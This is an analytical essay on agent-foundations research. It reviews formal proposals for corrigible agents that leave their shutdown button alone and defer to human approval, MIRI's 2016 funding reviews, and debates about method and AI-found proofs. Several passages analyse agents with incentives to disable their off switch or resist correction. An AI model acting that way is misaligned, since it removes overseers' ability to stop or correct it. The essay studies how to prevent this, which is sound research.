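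Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, presented at a workshop in January 2026, gives the agent an ordinary task but ranks it last of five objectives. The first four, in order, are waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding large side effects. The agent adds up its weighted scores on all five, and the weights are chosen so that the lower objectives can't outweigh the higher ones. If the task is worth between −10 and 10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval then lowers the agent's total score by 86 compared with waiting, while the most it could gain on truthfulness, side effects and the task together is 44 + 21 + 20 = 85.

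For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy meets every desideratum except the one about successors, which doesn't apply. A further theorem extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create other agents, and limits the probability of failure when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. But the first objective directly rewards waiting for approval, so it's not surprising that the agent waits. A drawback is that a person has to approve what the agent does, and the proof that people benefit on average assumes that this person stops every plan they should expect to be harmful.

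Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all five desiderata throughout a class of environments in which the agent can replace its rewards with much higher ones. An agent can still combine the objectives into one number, as Nayebi's does.

### Is the difficulty a myth?

Holtman thinks the 2015 paper started a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard. Its proofs show that one approach fails, and MIRI has never proved that all approaches must. In Holtman's view, that approach fails because Soares and colleagues used a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual. In the coin example, the correction should be based on what the agent would have got from the same toss if nobody had pressed the button. After tails, the agent would have got nothing, so the arm is useless. Holtman also expects corrigibility in this sense to take little to achieve in current systems.

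A reader of Holtman's work replied that solving the problem for an agent with a known utility function would be a real achievement, but would not show how to make an actual system corrigible. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing utility functions into them, and can't be sure what goals the systems end up with. Holtman answered that people can only speculate about how hard corrigibility would be to achieve in systems that don't exist yet.

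Holtman is right about the narrow problem. Several constructions avoid the failures that Soares and colleagues proved, and the coin example has a simple repair. But the successful proofs depend on conditions that are hard to guarantee outside a model, such as a universe without hostile forces, an agent that always loses something by resisting, or a complete list of forbidden actions. Most also assume that we can define safe shutdown. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the command comes while it is constructing a building. Stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

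### Two candidates for a theory

Hudson and Thornley come closest to a principled theory. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if, in whatever set of situations one chooses, the agent's best actions would be the same even if legitimate signals could no longer change its goal. The definition is short and general, and the transformation produces endless examples. The only arbitrary part is the size of the bonus, and any positive number works.

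But the definition admits agents that nobody would call corrigible. An agent that gets the same reward whatever happens satisfies it, because the agent is indifferent between all its actions and updates can't change which ones are best. Such an agent might still disable its button at random. The definition also doesn't cover successors, so Hudson adds a second definition and a list of forbidden actions.

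Thornley's condition explains more. Agents leave the button alone because they have no preference between lives of different lengths, and this holds for almost any preferences among lives of the same length. Thornley found the condition as Lakatos recommended, by taking a proof that the properties conflict and looking for an assumption to drop. The condition qualifies as a principled theory of the second and third desiderata, as long as resisting shutdown uses resources the agent wants for other things. The first is built into the button, and usefulness depends on how the agent weighs lives of different lengths, which Hudson disputes.

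Neither condition yields obedient successors without further assumptions. Holtman and Nayebi prove results that cover successors, but only for particular designs, and without identifying a general property that the designs share.

The desiderata had seemed to conflict because almost every goal gives an agent a reason to control its own shutdown button, but nobody had proved that they could not all be met together. Much in the early constructions was arbitrary, including the fixed weights and the value given to shutdown. Armstrong's correction influenced later work more clearly than most of the odd constructions in agent foundations did. Holtman kept its idea of calculating the balance when the button is pressed, and Hudson, fifteen years after Armstrong's report, kept that of rewarding the agent as if no update would come. Thornley's condition owes more to decision theory, where economists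 and philosophers had studied incomplete preferences since at least the 1960s, though the problem and the first theorems came from Soares and colleagues.

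## Could anyone tell in advance which constructions would pay off?

When the shutdown constructions were new, a researcher choosing among them would have had little except taste as a guide. In 2016, Open Philanthropy sought a better basis for judgment when it was deciding how much money to give MIRI, and asked twelve experts to assess some of the institute's recent work. Two of the papers they reviewed were forerunners of logical induction, so the reviews show what outsiders thought of these awkward papers just before the theory that united them became public.

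### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best results from the previous 18 months, with a preference for work by newer staff. MIRI sent five: Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem prover, an unfinished draft by Kosoy, the paper on inductive coherence, the paper on forecasting when answers arrive late, and logical induction, which nobody had yet written up. The twelve reviewers were four technical advisers to the foundation (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran the foundation's AI risk programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research.

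Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of the reviews, covering three papers. The theorem prover was reviewed most favorably. Its one external reviewer called it an "important milestone" and guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. The reviewer's main complaint was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried it on an actual self-updating program.

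The inductive coherence paper did worse. One external reviewer saw no reason to care about sequences in which each sentence implies the next, the subject of one of the paper's three conditions. The reviewer also pointed out that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. If day n takes 2^(2^n) steps, for example, the number of steps on day 10 has 309 digits. The other external reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods don't.

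Both external reviewers of the paper on late answers were unimpressed. One found gaps in a key proof, though they looked repairable, and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks. The other thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two, and did not expect the paper to lead to "significant future work".

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and that the work as a whole was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

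One of the foundation's advisers came close to seeing what mattered. This reviewer found no deep insight in inductive coherence, but thought it was perhaps more interesting that MIRI had a second notion of good reasoning and couldn't reconcile the two. The reviewer was "not super optimistic" but could imagine something coming of it. However, the reviewer got this idea from MIRI's own announcement of the papers.

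### Forecasts by someone who knew the ending

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked Soares, who then ran MIRI, to predict them. Soares (2016) published his forecasts and his replies to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*.

| Work | Forecast for external reviewers (bad / meh / good) | What the external reviewers thought |
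|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | One found it uninteresting, the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| Late answers | 35% / 57% / 8% | Both were negative |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% / 35% / 25% | Mixed, but unpublished |
| Theorem prover | 25% / 65% / 10% | The only reviewer was enthusiastic |

Soares also predicted that reviewers would criticise the paper on late answers for ignoring standard simplifications, and one did. He was wrong about the theorem prover, which he had given only a 10% chance of a good reception. He had also expected nobody to question whether the results were correct, but one reviewer did. Soares then admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

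Forecasts like these make the reviews hard to use as evidence. MIRI expected a lukewarm reception whether or not it had made progress, because the reviewers would not have time to learn why it cared about these problems. If a lukewarm review is equally likely in both cases, it should not change anybody's mind about whether MIRI made progress. But a funder can hardly accept that argument for long, since it could be used to excuse weak research as well as misunderstood research.

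In his replies, Soares agreed that neither forerunner of logical induction was compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in the relation between them, since the two approaches had seemed incompatible and attempts to combine them had led to something much more general. Soares had treated the two papers as one result in his forecasts, and gave a 70% chance that Christiano would see them together as real progress.

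But Soares already knew how the two papers fitted together. Garrabrant had found the uniting condition in February 2016, two months before MIRI released either paper. Beckstead's request for forecasts lists a "secret result" that only Christiano and Dewey would see. MIRI had asked the foundation to keep logical induction confidential while it was recruiting external reviewers, so those reviewers judged the two papers without knowing that anyone had united their results. Soares's reply explains why MIRI valued the pair, but it doesn't show that anyone could have seen its value from the two papers alone.

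Garrabrant's choices in 2015 are better evidence of foresight. According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he made inductive coherence a goal that July, before he had an algorithm for it, because he believed it would lead to sensible behaviour before the limit. He was therefore working on the right problem seven months before he solved it. However, this account was also written after the success, and people tend to forget hunches that failed.

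### Paying for the theory

On 6 September 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest MIRI had received up to then. Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it because it had doubts about the research. It gave the smaller grant partly because it didn't fully trust its own assessment. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about such questions the longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy also wanted more researchers and a wider range of approaches in the field, and thought MIRI deserved credit for explaining the alignment problem early. Garrabrant and colleagues posted *Logical Induction* six days after the announcement.

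Thirteen months later, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a machine learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding had reviewed logical induction very positively. The foundation had previously found nobody of comparable standing with an interest in AI safety who was as excited about MIRI's work. Another reason was that it had made several other grants in the area, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. The foundation was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now thought there was a stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

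The reviewer who changed the foundation's mind had read the finished theory, whereas the reviewers of 2016 had mostly read the work that led up to it. This is only one reviewer, but the contrast suggests that experts find it easier to recognise a good theory than a construction that will lead to one.

### Rules of thumb from practitioners

Yudkowsky had described his view of good research in an email exchange with Soares. The foundation saw parts of the email before the reviews began, and Soares later published them. In Yudkowsky's view, if MIRI's current solution to a problem looks hard, the researchers are still confused and are "grasping at complicated results" to understand the problem slightly better. He thought an idea that people could use in a real system would probably have a core that takes about three paragraphs to explain, and that readers who hadn't struggled with the problem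 would think they could have found it themselves. His example is Judea Pearl's work on causation, whose central idea is simple although many of the theorems about it are not.

This advice conflicts with how people normally judge mathematics. Open Philanthropy asked its external reviewers how long a graduate student would need to get similar results. For Yudkowsky, a short estimate need not count against an idea. It doesn't count in its favour either, since most easy results aren't important. Simplicity alone is a poor guide to success. The idea of logical induction can be conveyed in one sentence about gamblers, but Armstrong's equally simple correction for shutdown failed.

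Researchers also have a rule for when an unbounded solution seems unsatisfying: work out exactly what is wrong with it and add the missing requirement to the list of desiderata. The agent that exactly simulates its successor led to a new requirement this way.

The rule comes with two warnings. First, the assumptions may remove the difficulty and leave a trivial problem, as the exact simulation does. Second, a formula may only name the difficulty. AIXI treats itself as separate from the world, so it cannot consider that it might drop an anvil on its own head. To address this, somebody could define an agent that maximises the reward it expects from the world plus a term R, the value of everything its actions do to its own hardware. Nobody could turn that formula into a program, because nobody has explained how to calculate R.

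A typical sign of both mistakes is that the paper was easy to write. By that standard, the paper on late answers should have looked suspicious, since one reviewer thought a student could derive its main results in a day or two, and Soares agreed that the algorithm was easy to find. Yet it was one of the two papers whose relation to each other MIRI cared about. Yudkowsky advises distrusting results that look hard, so a researcher who also distrusts easy ones has to rely heavily on their own sense of whether the problem has become less confusing.

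Soares more or less accepted this. He described MIRI's method as pulling on loose threads to see where they lead, and thought choosing the threads depends on mathematical intuition, which is very hard to pass on. He hoped outsiders could judge MIRI's intuitions more easily once MIRI had a record of solving problems or failing to solve them.

### Would success matter?

Even someone who had foreseen logical induction in 2015 might have declined to fund it. Several of the foundation's advisers doubted that these logical problems would affect real systems. One expected future agents to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only when it helped, in which case Löb's theorem would not be much of an obstacle. Another thought the obstacle would probably disappear for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability much as people do.

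Soares largely agreed with the second adviser, since people manage to trust themselves most of the time, but he wanted a theory of how that is possible. He replied to the first adviser that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, the rule probably won't work well either. This is a fair point about rules that do approximate such a method. But a trained system may have learned something quite different, in which case an obstacle to the ideal method implies little about the system.

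The adviser who reviewed the inductive coherence paper objected more sharply that a system that misses patterns can still be safe if it is as uncertain as it should be, but an inductively coherent system may be certain today of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would eventually correct itself. This reviewer preferred research like double Q-learning, which fixes a fault in Q-learning, a standard training method. Q-learning takes the highest of several rough estimates, so it tends to overestimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two estimates is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, an average of 0.5. Double Q-learning chooses the action with one set of estimates and values it with another, which brings the average in this example back to 0.

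Soares thought such work was worthwhile but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI. He believed the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make very capable systems safe without understanding how they reason, and whether basic research could change which kind of system people build first.

Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Halfway through that period, all the most capable AI systems use deep learning, so this objection has become stronger.

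### Neither mathematics nor science

Altair started another argument about the method in August 2025, when he described the field in *Agent foundations* as neither mathematics nor science. Scientists look for theories that explain what they observe, and mathematicians may study axioms that describe nothing in the world. Altair uses mathematics to try to understand something real, but he doesn't yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones.

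Altair compares this to the theory of computation. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out that theory, without inventing the transistor, if they had needed it to save the world. He also believed that Turing developed the theory to build better computers. Commenters objected that Turing wrote his 1936 paper to answer a question in pure logic, and Altair admitted that he wasn't very confident. If the commenters are right, the example still shows that a theory can come before the machines, but not that people can produce one on purpose because they need it.

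An anonymous commenter suspected that computation is unusual in having such a neat theory. The commenter argued that Altair could also test his ideas on people and existing AI models, and that if a theory of agents applies to neither, there is little reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous system. Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, a branch of physics that mostly concerns energies far beyond the reach of experiments.

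Altair answered that he does want testable predictions about current systems, but after more than three years he had no theory definite enough to test, and he thought he might need a few more. Cole Wyeth, who has worked on reflective oracles, gave an example of a successful prediction. He had expected language models to be fairly good at predicting the output of random programs without special training, and they apparently are. He called the evidence "very loose". It supports the theory of prediction behind AIXI but is barely relevant to constructions like Fallenstein's sequence.

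### The constructions nobody remembers

The anonymous commenter also argued that people overrate abstract mathematics because they hear only about the parts that turned out to be useful. For example, suppose mathematicians produce 200 odd constructions and 10 of them (5%) lead to a theory. If people remember all 10 successes but only 5 of the failures, two-thirds of the constructions they know about succeeded.

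A commenter called aysja replied that most experiments come to nothing too, and that a few ideas reached mainly by thinking, such as Turing machines and Einstein's account of simultaneity, were valuable enough to make up for many failures. The anonymous commenter saw an important difference between experiments and mathematics, because scientists can drop a theory when an experiment contradicts it, but a mathematician can go on proving correct theorems about the wrong model forever.

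Both have a point. A method that succeeds once in 200 attempts is still worthwhile if that success is worth more than the effort spent on all 200. But judging this requires knowing the success rate, and nobody seems to have kept count.

Researchers occasionally publish their failures, but only the interesting ones. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant (2015) described an algorithm that samples random programs, favouring short ones, and fails the Benford test. He included it only because he found its failure "surprising and insightful".

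It would be better to look at a batch of constructions that researchers wrote up before anyone knew what would come of them. The notes from MIRI's December 2013 workshop come close, because the participants finished them within days. They include Fallenstein's descending sequence and the Monster, neither of which became a principled theory, and the procrastination paradox, which has lasted better as a limit on what such constructions can do. One workshop's notes are too few to give a success rate, but a field could get one by keeping lists of new constructions and returning to them ten years later.

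### When machines find the constructions

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers on a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They had assumed the same about APSP, the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the usual exponent is 3. The paper lowered the exponent to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

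According to a note on the write-up by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two authors then simplified and strengthened. The result resembles a toy existence proof because it shows that something is possible but has no practical use. For a list of a billion numbers, n² is only about 1.7% larger than n^1.9992, and extra overhead in the new method could easily cancel that gain.

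If proofs became easy to produce, a researcher in agent foundations with five desiderata could ask for a construction that has all of them, or a proof that none exists, and then repeat the request with each desideratum removed or weakened. Hardy did something similar for Weierstrass's function when he worked out exactly which values of a and b give a curve without slopes. These variations would also produce several constructions where researchers now have one, making it easier to see what the constructions have in common. A program can also record every failed attempt, so researchers could finally calculate a success rate.

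Speed matters too, because MIRI's leaders gave up on this research when they expected its results to come too late. But AI that speeds up the mathematics may also speed up the development of more capable AI, leaving less time to use the results.

Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, argues that economists who use language models to develop theories can now produce proofs easily but struggle to trust them, because a model will offer a convincing proof whether or not the theorem is true. Proof-checking software can solve that problem, but it can't check whether the formal requirements capture what the researcher wanted. For example, an agent that never acts meets a badly written requirement not to resist correction, and an automatic search may well find that agent first because it is so simple. Harms's formula for corrigibility had a misplaced minus sign, so it would have failed to capture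 what was intended even if software had checked every proof about it.

People may also understand less. Garrabrant learned how to state the Benford test exactly, and got a sense of what made it hard, by failing to pass it for months. Someone who receives a working algorithm in an afternoon may never learn those things. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the model's proof, but experts can't do that for every construction a machine produces.

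AI may be more useful for the step from construction to theory. Anthropic (2026) describes a physics paper in which physicists chose a problem about the quantities they use to calculate how particles scatter, and a model found a simple formula behind some very complicated expressions. The physicists have since used the same approach for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Finding the formula was much like what Garrabrant did when he found one condition behind two awkward algorithms. But the physicists began with algebraic expressions that a model could search for patterns, whereas researchers in agent foundations often have a single construction and no agreement on which of its features matter.
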